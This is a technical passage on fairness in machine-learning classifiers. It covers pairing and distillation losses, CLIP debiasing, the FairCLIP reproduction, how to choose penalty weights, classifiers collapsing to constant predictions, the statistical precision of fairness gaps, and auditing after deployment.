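The choice of teacher matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10B, Jung and colleagues compared four teachers, from the one most sensitive to contrast to the least sensitive:

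| Teacher | Teacher's decisions changed by contrast (%) | Student's group gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with pairing | 41.46 | 12.65 |
| Ordinary | 21.38 | 7.30 |
| Already distilled | 11.66 | 4.89 |
| Trained on data with balanced contrast | 10.81 | 4.01 |

When the teacher was trained with pairing, the student's group gap was 34.49 on CelebA and 9.26 on LFW. The LFW gap was worse than with ordinary training. Using an already distilled teacher made little difference on the face datasets. Developers should therefore measure how sensitive a teacher is to the correlated cue before using it, which again requires knowing the cue.

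Annotators had rejected most of the edited test photographs, so Jung and colleagues tested how bad pairs affect distillation by spoiling some of the training pairs in CIFAR-10B. In half of the spoiled pairs the noise barely changed, and in the other half the object class changed along with the noise. The group gap rose from 7.30 with no spoiled pairs to 11.41 with 20% spoiled and 14.94 with 60% spoiled, still well below the 27.46 of ordinary training. The pair gap stayed between 2.77% and 3.01%, so a developer who monitored only the pair gap would not have noticed that the group gap had doubled.

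### Combining edited photographs with group-fairness methods

Methods other than distillation also reduced both gaps. Jung and colleagues tested methods that directly target the group gap, both alone and with edited photographs. The table shows two of them, MFD and LBC. MFD matches the distributions of the groups' features using the maximum mean discrepancy. LBC repeatedly trains the classifier and adjusts the weight of each group's examples until the group gap shrinks.

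| Training method | Changed, CelebA (%) | Changed, LFW (%) | Group gap, CelebA | Group gap, LFW | Accuracy, CelebA (%) | Accuracy, LFW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFD | 4.61 | 16.07 | 19.00 | 2.15 | 94.37 | 90.47 |
| MFD and augmentation | 3.87 | 19.36 | 14.36 | 2.47 | 93.78 | 89.90 |
| LBC | 6.24 | 15.76 | 22.61 | 3.56 | 94.92 | 90.71 |
| LBC and pairing | 4.72 | 8.33 | 22.78 | 3.02 | 95.12 | 89.92 |
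| Distillation and pairing | 4.44 | 7.94 | 13.23 | 1.88 | 93.08 | 89.26 |

On CelebA, MFD with augmentation did about as well as distillation. Its group gap was 1.13 points larger but varied by 4.39 points between runs, and it had slightly fewer changed decisions and higher accuracy. On LFW, MFD with augmentation had more changed decisions than ordinary training. Distillation was therefore more dependable, although two face datasets are limited evidence.

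LBC with pairing kept nearly all the accuracy on CelebA but lost some of the reduction in the group gap. But when Jung and colleagues added the pairing loss to a method that penalises the covariance between group and classifier score, the CelebA group gap rose from 34.04 to 51.63. The pairing loss seems to have undone the effect of the group penalty.

### Classifiers of text, voice and face

Chiang and colleagues tested their fused depression classifier on 56 interviews from the E-DAIC dataset. They used text embeddings from two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, and trained a classifier for each combination of inputs. The table gives the accuracy before any fairness intervention, and the gap in true positive rates between the sexes.

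| Input | Accuracy, Qwen2-VL | Gap, Qwen2-VL | Accuracy, Phi-3.5 | Gap, Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.679 | 0.153 | 0.714 | 0.250 |
| Voice | 0.375 | 0.165 | 0.696 | 0.000 |
| Face | 0.304 | 0.000 | 0.357 | 0.206 |
| Text and face | 0.571 | 0.418 | 0.661 | 0.224 |
| Text, voice and face | 0.607 | 0.306 | 0.625 | 0.106 |

Of the 56 people, 39 were not depressed, so a classifier that always predicts "not depressed" has an accuracy of 39/56 = 0.696. The fused classifiers were right for only 34 and 35 people. In the experiments on fused embeddings, only the classifier that used Phi-3.5's text embeddings alone did better than always predicting "not depressed", and it was right for 40 people.

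With the fairness penalty added, at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the classifiers labelled everyone as not depressed. They missed all 17 depressed people, so the F1 score was zero. A reader who saw only the accuracy of 0.696 and the gap of zero would conclude that the penalty had improved both.

The penalty was not necessarily the cause. Without it, the voice classifier in the Phi-3.5 column had already collapsed to predicting "not depressed", and the face classifier in the Qwen2-VL column had collapsed to predicting "depressed". According to the paper's description, the voice and face classifiers don't use the vision-language model, so the two columns should differ only by chance in those rows. Yet the accuracy for voice is 0.375 in one and 0.696 in the other. If training varies this much, we can conclude little from the difference between the fused gaps of 0.306 and 0.106. Only 17 people contribute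 to each gap, and if about half of them are women, one more correct diagnosis changes the rate for either sex by 11 to 13 percentage points.

The experiment provides even less evidence about pairing losses, because Chiang and colleagues neither constructed pairs nor measured a pair gap. We can't infer from it how often, or at what loss weight, training with real pairs would produce a classifier that gives the same answer for every input.

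A zero gap was also misleading when Chiang and colleagues asked the two models directly for a diagnosis, with and without rules telling them to ignore sex and race. With the rules, Qwen2-VL called 55 of the 56 people depressed, including all 17 who were, so both true positive rates were 1, which they describe as perfect equal opportunity. Without the rules, it called 54 people depressed and the gap was also zero. For Phi-3.5-Vision, the rules lowered accuracy from 0.804 to 0.679 and slightly widened the gap, from 0.069 to 0.097.

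### Image searches with CLIP

Studies of the image-text model CLIP usually measure which people appear in image searches rather than how often a classifier makes errors. A researcher searches a collection of photographs with a neutral description and counts the groups among the top results. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, in *Supplementary Materials for Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, define the skew of one search as

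$$\text{MaxSkew} = \max_a \ln\frac{p_a}{1/n}$$

where n is the number of groups and p_a is the share of group a among the top 1,000 results. They average this over many searches. With two groups, a skew of 0.218 means that one group has about 62% of the results, and a skew of zero means an even split. This is a group gap, and it resembles demographic parity more than equalized odds.

Zhang and colleagues' joint debiasing method trains on pairs of texts that differ in one attribute. For one version of CLIP, it reduced the skew between the sexes on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, from 0.218 to 0.080, which corresponds to the more common sex's share falling from about 62% to 54%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fell only from 68.31% to 68.05%. A method that corrects only the text embeddings gave a skew of 0.161 and an accuracy of 65.07%.

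The counterfactual part of the training accounted for most of the reduction in skew. The skew was 0.167 without it and 0.095 without the part that aligns the corrections of images and texts. But the counterfactual part also includes the loss that preserves the images' similarities to texts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the text pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not report the pair gap, which is how much an image's similarity to a text changes when the person's apparent sex changes.

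The improvement transferred poorly to some other datasets. On full-body photographs from the FACET dataset, the skew between the sexes fell only from 0.478 to 0.446. Some of this skew may come from the dataset itself, because the formula assumes equal shares even if the photographs contain more of one group. In a test on race, Zhang and colleagues trained the largest version of CLIP on UTKFace, a face dataset. The skew fell from 0.548 to 0.415 on UTKFace but rose from 0.538 to 0.761 on FairFace, another face dataset. On FairFace, the most over-represented group went from about 1.7 times its equal share, on average, to about 2.1 times.

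*They're All Doctors* (Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used counterfactual images instead of texts. A language model wrote about 8,300 captions for some 270 professions, such as "A chef garnishing a dish in a professional kitchen setup." An image generator then made three pictures for each caption. A second generator repainted the visible parts of the body in each picture four times, changing skin colour, hair and other features but not the clothes or background. This gave about 100,000 images in which a person's appearance varies independently of the surroundings.

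They fine-tuned CLIP on these images with its usual loss, which pulls each image towards its caption, and a second loss that pulls the versions of one picture towards each other and away from other pictures. They then averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. On FairFace, the skew fell from 0.26 to 0.13 for sex and from 0.41 to 0.25 for race. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68% to 61%, a far larger drop than with the method of Zhang and colleagues, but performance on a standard image retrieval test stayed the same.

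Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured recall, the share of relevant photographs that a search finds, for ten groups defined by sex and race. Recall is closer to a true positive rate than skew is. It rose in every group, from 0.82 to 0.86 for the worst-served group and from 0.90 to 0.92 for the best-served, which narrowed the gap between them from 8 to 6 points. The researchers did not report whether CLIP gave similar scores to repainted versions of the same picture.

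Adding the loss that directly compares the versions of a picture made little difference. In a separate test, the skew for race was 0.41 with CLIP's usual loss alone and 0.39 with both losses at equal weight. At some other weights, the least-represented group became even more under-represented. The added loss probably had little effect because all the versions of a picture share one caption, so the usual loss already pulls them towards the same point. As with augmentation for text, a balanced set of examples can provide much of the benefit of a pairing loss.

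Lian and colleagues report that their newer correction, which needs no training, improves fairness in classification, retrieval and image generation, both for single groups and for combinations such as sex and race. These results, too, compare groups. Several methods can therefore reduce group skew in CLIP, but there is still hardly any evidence on whether the same person would get the same result if their apparent sex or race were changed.

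### Medical images with text

Rahman and colleagues trained networks to outline parts of the eye using rewritten text prompts. They compared the best and worst overlap with the correct outline across ten groups defined by sex, race, ethnicity and language. For one network, their method reduced the relative difference from 5.61% to 2.08% for the optic cup and from 9.09% to 2.82% for the rim around it. Average overlap rose by about half a percentage point for both. They did not measure how much the outline changed when only the description of the patient in the prompt changed.

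The rewritten prompts may have contributed little to this improvement. The training also normalises the features using statistics from each group and penalises differences between the groups' scores. When Rahman and colleagues left out the normalisation, the differences were 4.13% and 7.36%, so more than half of the improvement depended on normalisation. Some of the published scores are hard to reconcile. Before the intervention, a second network had average overlaps of 83.22 for men, 87.45 for women and 87.37 overall, which would require about 98% of the patients to be women. The first network's scores after the intervention would require about 97% of them to be men.

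A loss defined on groups can fail in a similar way to a pairing loss. FairCLIP, published in 2024 for diagnosing glaucoma from eye scans, fine-tunes CLIP on scans and clinical notes with a loss that penalises differences between groups in how well each scan matches its own note. In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on 10,000 patients, with 2,000 in the test set. They found that the published code did not match the published formula and had used the test set to choose the final model. They therefore tested both the original code, with model selection corrected, and a version that follows the formula.

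The original code did what the loss asks. After fine-tuning for race, the distance between the scores of Black patients and those of all patients fell from about 12,200 to 31, and for Asian patients from about 4,800 to 29. But the diagnoses did not become fairer or more accurate:

| Attribute | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary fine-tuning | Equalized-odds gap, FairCLIP | AUC, ordinary fine-tuning | AUC, FairCLIP |
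|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 12.14 ± 7.02 | 14.89 ± 3.26 | 70.14 | 66.34 |
| Sex | 6.24 ± 6.54 | 9.43 ± 1.80 | 70.14 | 65.69 |
| Ethnicity | 16.09 ± 5.59 | 11.41 ± 7.66 | 70.14 | 65.33 |
| Language | 17.39 ± 11.50 | 9.33 ± 9.15 | 70.14 | 64.23 |

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, here multiplied by 100, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs. The gaps for ethnicity and language fell on average, but by amounts comparable to the variation between runs. One group makes up 95.8% of the patients for ethnicity and 97.3% for language, so the rates for the other groups are calculated from few patients. The version that follows the formula gave equally mixed results. It came close to ordinary fine-tuning for sex, the attribute on which Bakker and colleagues tuned its settings, but its AUC for race was only 59.54.

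One likely reason is that the penalty and the diagnosis use different scores. The penalty compares how well scans match their own clinical notes, while the diagnosis depends on whether a scan is closer to "A photo of glaucoma" or to "A photo of non-glaucoma". Two groups can have the same distribution of the first score and still differ in the second.

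## Choosing the penalty weight and testing the classifier

The published FairCLIP code chose its final model on the test set, which tends to make results look better than they would on new patients. A developer who tries many penalty weights can easily make the same mistake. The following order of work avoids it:

1. Set aside test data and test pairs. Keep both members of a pair, and all recordings of one person, on the same side of the split.
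2. Write down the rule for choosing between models.
3. Train models with λ = 0 and with a range of larger weights, each from several random starting points.
4. On validation data, plot accuracy, pair gap and group gap against λ.
5. Apply the rule, then measure the chosen model once on the test data.

### Sweeping λ

The useful range of λ depends on the units of the penalty, so the values tested should be spaced by factors instead of equal steps. Jung and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 100. For a first guess, *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) suggests dividing the validation loss of the λ = 0 model by that model's penalty. If the loss is 0.58 and the penalty is 2, the search starts around 0.29. The paper keeps the other training settings fixed during the sweep and tunes them again once λ is chosen. The retuned model should go through the validation checks again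 before anyone uses the test set.

A coarse sweep can miss the best value, because fairness may not improve steadily as the weight increases. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), raising the weight of a group penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the demographic parity gap on the Adult income data from 6.7 to 2.8, but fairness got much worse again at 0.1. To save computing time on large networks, *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) proposes training small models at many values of the weight λ and extrapolating the resulting accuracy–fairness curve to larger ones.

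### Fixing the rule beforehand

The invented sweep below uses Jung and colleagues' rule, which is to choose the model with the smallest pair gap among those with at least 98% of the ordinary classifier's validation accuracy.

| λ | Accuracy | Pair gap | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.140 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.898 | 0.070 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.885 | 0.020 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.860 | 0.005 | 0.14 |

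The floor is 0.98 × 0.900 = 0.882, so the rule selects λ = 1, although the group gap is larger at that weight than with ordinary training. If the developer also requires the group gap not to grow, the choice is λ = 0.1. Either rule is defensible, provided the developer chooses it before seeing the table.

A model can pass on validation data and still miss the floor on test data, as the distilled classifier did on CelebA. The pairing classifier did the same on the synthetic CIFAR-10B images, where its test accuracy was 75.26% and the floor was 76.45%. This is likely to happen often, because a larger λ usually lowers both the pair gap and accuracy, so the rule tends to select models just above the floor. A developer who must have 98% should require a margin above the floor on validation data.

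Noise also affects which weight is selected. Jung and colleagues report test results for several distillation weights on CelebA. With a weight of 7, which they used for their main result, 4.44% of decisions changed and accuracy was 93.08%, while a weight of 0.1 gave 3.03% and 94.13%. Only the group gap was slightly better at 7 (13.23 points against 14.45). The test used 230 pairs, so differences of this size may mean very little.

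Some rules let fairness make up for lost accuracy. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) rescales accuracy loss to run from 0 at the unpenalised model's accuracy to 1 at an accuracy of 0.5, and minimises

$$\alpha \times \text{unfairness} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{accuracy loss}$$

averaged over five-fold cross-validation. Suppose one model has a rescaled unfairness of 0.3 and an accuracy loss of 0.1, and a useless constant model has 0 and 1. At α = 0.5 their scores are 0.2 and 0.5, so the first model wins. At α = 0.9 they are 0.28 and 0.10, and the constant model wins.

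### When the constant classifier wins

The training objective can favour a constant classifier for the same reason. Such a classifier has no pair gap, so its total loss is simply its cross-entropy, H. If a useful classifier has cross-entropy L and penalty P, the constant one has the lower total whenever

$$H - L < \lambda P$$

Consider the depression test of Chiang and colleagues, with 17 depressed people among 56. The best constant prediction gives everyone a probability of 17/56, or 0.304. Its average loss is

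$$-\tfrac{17}{56}\ln\tfrac{17}{56} - \tfrac{39}{56}\ln\tfrac{39}{56} \approx 0.614$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A classifier that reaches 0.58 gains only 0.034. At λ = 0.5 it loses to the constant once its penalty exceeds 0.034/0.5 = 0.068, and at λ = 0.1 once it exceeds 0.34. If the penalty is a squared difference in logits, 0.068 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.26, or roughly six percentage points of probability. A strong classifier is much safer. With a cross-entropy of 0.15, it could bear a penalty of 0.93 at λ = 0.5.

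The inequality also shows that the suggested starting value for λ can be too high. Dividing the loss by the penalty gives 0.29 in the earlier example, but a classifier with a loss of 0.58 and a penalty of 2 has a higher total loss than the constant classifier once λ exceeds (H − L)/P = 0.034/2 = 0.017. For a weak classifier, (H − L)/P is a better starting point for the sweep.

When a classifier has a higher total loss than a constant one, training may still find a third classifier with a lower loss than both. Ideally, this classifier drops the attribute cue and keeps the task signal. Failing that, training can multiply all the differences between people's logits by a factor s. When s is small, cross-entropy falls below that of a constant classifier by an amount proportional to s, while a squared penalty is proportional to s². Some small s therefore always gives a lower total loss than a constant,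 provided the scores carry any information about the label. An absolute penalty is also proportional to s, so it can push the scores all the way to a constant.

As shrinkage increases, the classifier's decisions become identical before its scores do. The constant probability of 0.304 corresponds to a logit of −0.83. If shrinkage leaves everyone's logit within 0.8 of that value, the classifier labels all 56 people "not depressed" at a cut-off of 0.5, even if it still ranks them sensibly. The area under the ROC curve distinguishes this case from a real loss of information.

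If class weights make each class count for half of the loss, the best constant probability is 0.5 and the best constant loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The useful classifier's loss has to be recomputed with the same weights, so the margin may grow or shrink. This weighting removes the pull towards the majority class, but a classifier whose logits all lie near zero can still label everyone positive or everyone negative. The scale of the weights also matters, because multiplying the loss on depressed people by 39/17 without dividing by the total weight raises the best constant loss to 0.965, which has the same effect as lowering λ by 28%.

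Chiang and colleagues used class weights and did not establish why their penalised models collapsed. A constant classifier has no feature attributions, so the inequality also applies to their attribution penalty. But some of their models collapsed without any penalty. To test whether the penalty caused a collapse, a developer would record the two loss terms separately and rerun the training at λ = 0 from the same starting points.

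### What fairness has to cost

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and it helps to know how much before blaming the training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, work this out under two assumptions. The background variables U are independent of A, and anyone who knows a person's X and A can recover U exactly, so each person has a single counterfactual. The best counterfactually fair predictor is then an average of two predictions by the best unrestricted predictor φ*:

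$$\phi_{\text{fair}}(x, a) = P(A=a)\,\phi^*(x, a) + P(A=a')\,\phi^*(x', a')$$

where x′ is the person's counterfactual features. The increase in cross-entropy is at least I(A; Y | U), the information that A gives about the outcome once U is known. No counterfactually fair method can do better.

For example, suppose the two groups are equally large, and people with a certain background repay a loan with probability 0.8 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1. The fair prediction is 0.7 for both. Average cross-entropy rises by 0.024 nats, from 0.587 to 0.611, but no decision changes at a cut-off of 0.5, so accuracy stays the same. If the probabilities are instead 0.8 and 0.4, the unrestricted predictor approves only group 0 and is right 70% of the time. The fair prediction is 0.6, so everyone gets a loan and accuracy falls to 60%.

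Inaccurate counterfactuals add to the problem, but only by a limited amount. If φ* changes by at most K per unit of distance and each constructed counterfactual lies within ε of the true one, the remaining gap is at most Kε. For example, if K = 2 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.2.

Zhou and colleagues also mix the fair and ordinary predictions in different proportions, which gives a curve of error against unfairness without retraining. This curve is a good baseline for a sweep of λ. If models trained with a pairing loss have both larger gaps and larger errors than the mixtures, the problem is in the loss or its tuning. The comparison needs a counterfactual for every test example. The evidence for the method comes from synthetic data and simulated law-school records, not from embeddings.

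*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a similar formula for numerical predictions and shows that the extra error is no larger than a measure of the best unrestricted predictor's unfairness. Its fair predictor gives the same prediction to two students who are equally strong relative to their own groups. This requires assuming that people keep their relative position when A changes, as with ρ = 1 in the earlier example.

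Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, reach a much bleaker conclusion about decisions under a budget, such as college admissions with limited places. They prove that, subject to mild conditions, a counterfactually fair policy is strongly Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. This means there is another policy within the budget that everyone who values graduation and is neutral or favourable towards diversity would prefer. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, alternative policies produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

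A second theorem shows that a lottery is the only fair policy if an applicant with any given test score might have had any other score as a member of the other group. Fairness requires the highest chance of admission that any applicant has to equal the average chance of all the applicants that person might have been. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group has this maximum chance. By the same reasoning, so does everyone in the first group. If the college also knows applicants' ages, and age has no causal connection to race, a fair policy may use age but still not the test score.

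This result differs from that of Zhou and colleagues because the causal model is different. If changing race shifts every score by the same constant, each applicant has one counterfactual score, and a policy with suitably different thresholds for the two groups is fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues regard such constant shifts as exceptional. In the standard normal example, ρ = 1 permits a useful fair policy, while any ρ strictly between −1 and 1 permits only a lottery. The data cannot determine ρ, so they cannot determine how much usefulness is lost by requiring exact fairness. A pairing loss avoids the lottery because its pair generator supplies only one or a few definite counterfactuals, and because the loss allows a gap. The dominance result counts only graduates and diversity, so it does not cover people who value equal treatment for its own sake.

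Both results measure the cost in the population that supplied the data. Theorem 1 of Anthis and Veitch concerns a different population, one without the selection that biased the data. Among counterfactually fair predictors, take the one with the lowest loss on the biased training distribution. This predictor has the lowest loss of all predictors on the unbiased population, fair or not, if either of two conditions holds:

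- The association between Y and A comes from selection on the label, and the label is equally common in both populations.
- The association comes from selection on the predictors.

The association must also be purely spurious, as in their other theorem. A then doesn't improve predictions in the unbiased population, so ignoring it doesn't make them worse. The first condition is hard to meet. In the earlier hospital example, ill people are more likely to have laboratory tests, so illness is probably more common in the data than among all patients. The theorem does not cover measurement error, because the training labels are then wrong in a way that depends on how the errors arose.

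A drop in accuracy on held-out data from the same biased source may therefore be weak evidence of a drop in accuracy in use. If a developer can get even a modest, reliably labeled random sample of the people the classifier will serve, the accuracy floor should apply to that sample.

### Tests before release

Each test below can expose a failure that the training pairs would miss.

| Test | Failure it can expose |
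|---|---|
| Pairs from a second generator | The classifier ignores one editor's changes but still uses the attribute |
| Identity terms absent from training | The penalty worked only for the listed words |
| Edits to a correlated cue alone | Training moved the classifier's reliance onto that cue |
| Group gaps on unedited, labelled data | Error rates differ because of features that no edit changes |
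| Each modality edited alone, and each used alone | Effects cancel in the full edit, or one channel escaped the edits |
| A probe for A in the embedding | A later head could still use the attribute |
| Balanced accuracy and the share of positive predictions | The classifier has collapsed |

The group test needs unedited data because a group gap can remain when the pair gap is exactly zero, as Chen and colleagues found with occupations.

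The cue test requires a candidate cue to edit. Jung and colleagues trained linear probes on the pairing classifier's features, and these can help narrow the candidates. The best ones are attributes that the probes recover well and that correlate strongly with A without being caused by it. If labels are missing, CLIP can supply approximate ones. On CelebA, this search ruled out "mouth slightly open" because it correlated weakly with sex and was hard to recover.

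If a probe can predict A from the embeddings, that does not show that the current head is unfair, but all the tests must be repeated for any new head trained on the stored embeddings.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so any constant classifier scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy can hide a collapse. With all three inputs, the unpenalised classifier that used Qwen2-VL text embeddings had an accuracy of 0.607. A floor at 98% of that would be 0.595, and the collapsed classifier would pass with an accuracy of 0.696 and no gap. Chiang and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's kappa beside every fairness result and rejecting any intervention whose fairness gain coincides with a collapse in prediction. Kappa measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance and is zero for a constant classifier.

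### How precisely a test measures a gap

Of the 17 depressed people in that test, suppose 8 belong to one sex and 9 to the other. If the true positive rates are near one half, the standard error of the gap between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{9}} \approx 0.24$$

With a standard error of 0.24, a 95% interval extends about 0.48 on either side of the measured gap. The gap with Phi-3.5-Vision's text embeddings was 0.388 for text and voice together and 0.106 when the face was added, so neither is distinguishable from zero. Reporting the gap without its sign makes this worse, because even with no true difference, chance alone would produce an average reported gap of about 0.19.

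The table gives the standard error for larger tests.

| Positives in each group | Rates near 0.5 | Rates near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 800 | 0.025 | 0.015 |

To measure a gap to within about 0.10, a developer needs 200 positives in each group if the rates are near one half. At 17 positives per 56 people, this takes about 1,300 people. These figures assume independent observations. Another dataset that Chiang and colleagues used has 44 sessions from only 11 participants, so it provides much less information than 44 separate people would.

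Pair gaps are easier to measure because each example is compared with its own counterfactual. If the decision differs within 2.53% of 230 pairs, the standard error is about one percentage point. That is small enough to distinguish 2.53% from the ordinary classifier's 10.26%, but not to distinguish it clearly from 4.44%.

Training adds uncertainty of its own. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports that how stable fairness was from one sample to another differed between training and test data. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, propose a nested bootstrap to measure both kinds of variation:

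1. Draw a sample of the data with replacement and split it into training and validation parts.
2. Resample the training part many times and fit a model to each resample.
3. Measure every model's accuracy and unfairness on the validation part.
4. Repeat from the beginning with a new sample, then examine accuracy and unfairness jointly across all the models.

With 50 outer and 20 inner samples, this takes 1,000 training runs for each λ, which is practical for a small head on stored embeddings but rarely for a fine-tuned encoder. Because the resampling comes before the split, copies of the same person's data can end up in both parts of the split, and a flexible network may memorise them. Keeping all of a person's copies in the same part avoids this.

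Panero and colleagues suggest choosing λ with a loss that penalises gaps above the permitted limit more heavily than gaps below it. The pinball loss, for instance, could add 0.9 for each unit above the limit and 0.1 for each unit below it. If the limit is 0.05, a model with a gap of 0.07 has a loss of 0.018, and one with a gap of 0.03 has a loss of 0.002. Averaging this loss over all the runs favours a λ that reliably keeps the gap within the limit over one that did so in a single lucky run.

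### Auditing after deployment

New inputs may contain identity terms, accents or image styles that no test covered. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, propose checking every prediction as the classifier makes it. Besides the classifier F, the developer trains a second model S to predict the sensitive attribute from the same input. The sensitivity of a prediction is

$$PS(x) = |\nabla S(x)| \cdot |\nabla F(x)|$$

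Each gradient lists how strongly a model's output responds to a small change in each feature, and the bars make every entry positive. The product is large if the features that reveal the attribute also drive the prediction. The developer records the average product on test data, and the system raises an alarm when the product for a new prediction is far above that average. A person or a default rule then makes the decision. The method requires the attribute when training S but not when the system is in use. It also requires access to the internals of both models, so journalists and other outsiders cannot apply it.

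False alarms are possible because S learns correlations as well as causes. In the three-coordinate example, suppose S has the gradient (0, 0.7, 0.3) and the head has weights (1, 0, 0.8). The head gives the attribute cue zero weight, but the sensitivity is still 0.24, all of it from the correlated cue.

Maughan and colleagues tested the method on the Adult income dataset and the COMPAS dataset on reoffending. They counted a prediction as a likely violation if it differed from that of a second classifier trained on augmented data, and measured how well sensitivity identified these cases. After full training, the area under the ROC curve was 0.66 to 0.70 on Adult and 0.75 to 0.78 on COMPAS, where 0.5 is chance. The augmentation changed only the recorded attribute, so some predictions may have been wrongly counted as violations. Even if the labels are correct, these scores are too low for sensitivity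 to be the only safeguard.

If F and S are both linear in the embedding up to a final sigmoid, each model's gradient points in the same direction for everyone and varies only in length. The sensitivity is then highest for people whose scores on both models are near 0.5, so the alarm mainly marks borderline cases. Like the attribution penalty, the sensitivity also changes when the axes of the embedding rotate, even though the predictions stay the same.

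A developer with a fast pair generator can measure the pair gap directly on live data. For text, the system can swap the identity words in each incoming message, run the classifier again and record the difference. This takes one extra pass per message, but it misses the effect of any identity cue that the generator leaves unchanged. Measuring group gaps still requires true outcomes and group labels, so the developer has to collect them for a regular random sample of cases, including people whom the classifier turned down.
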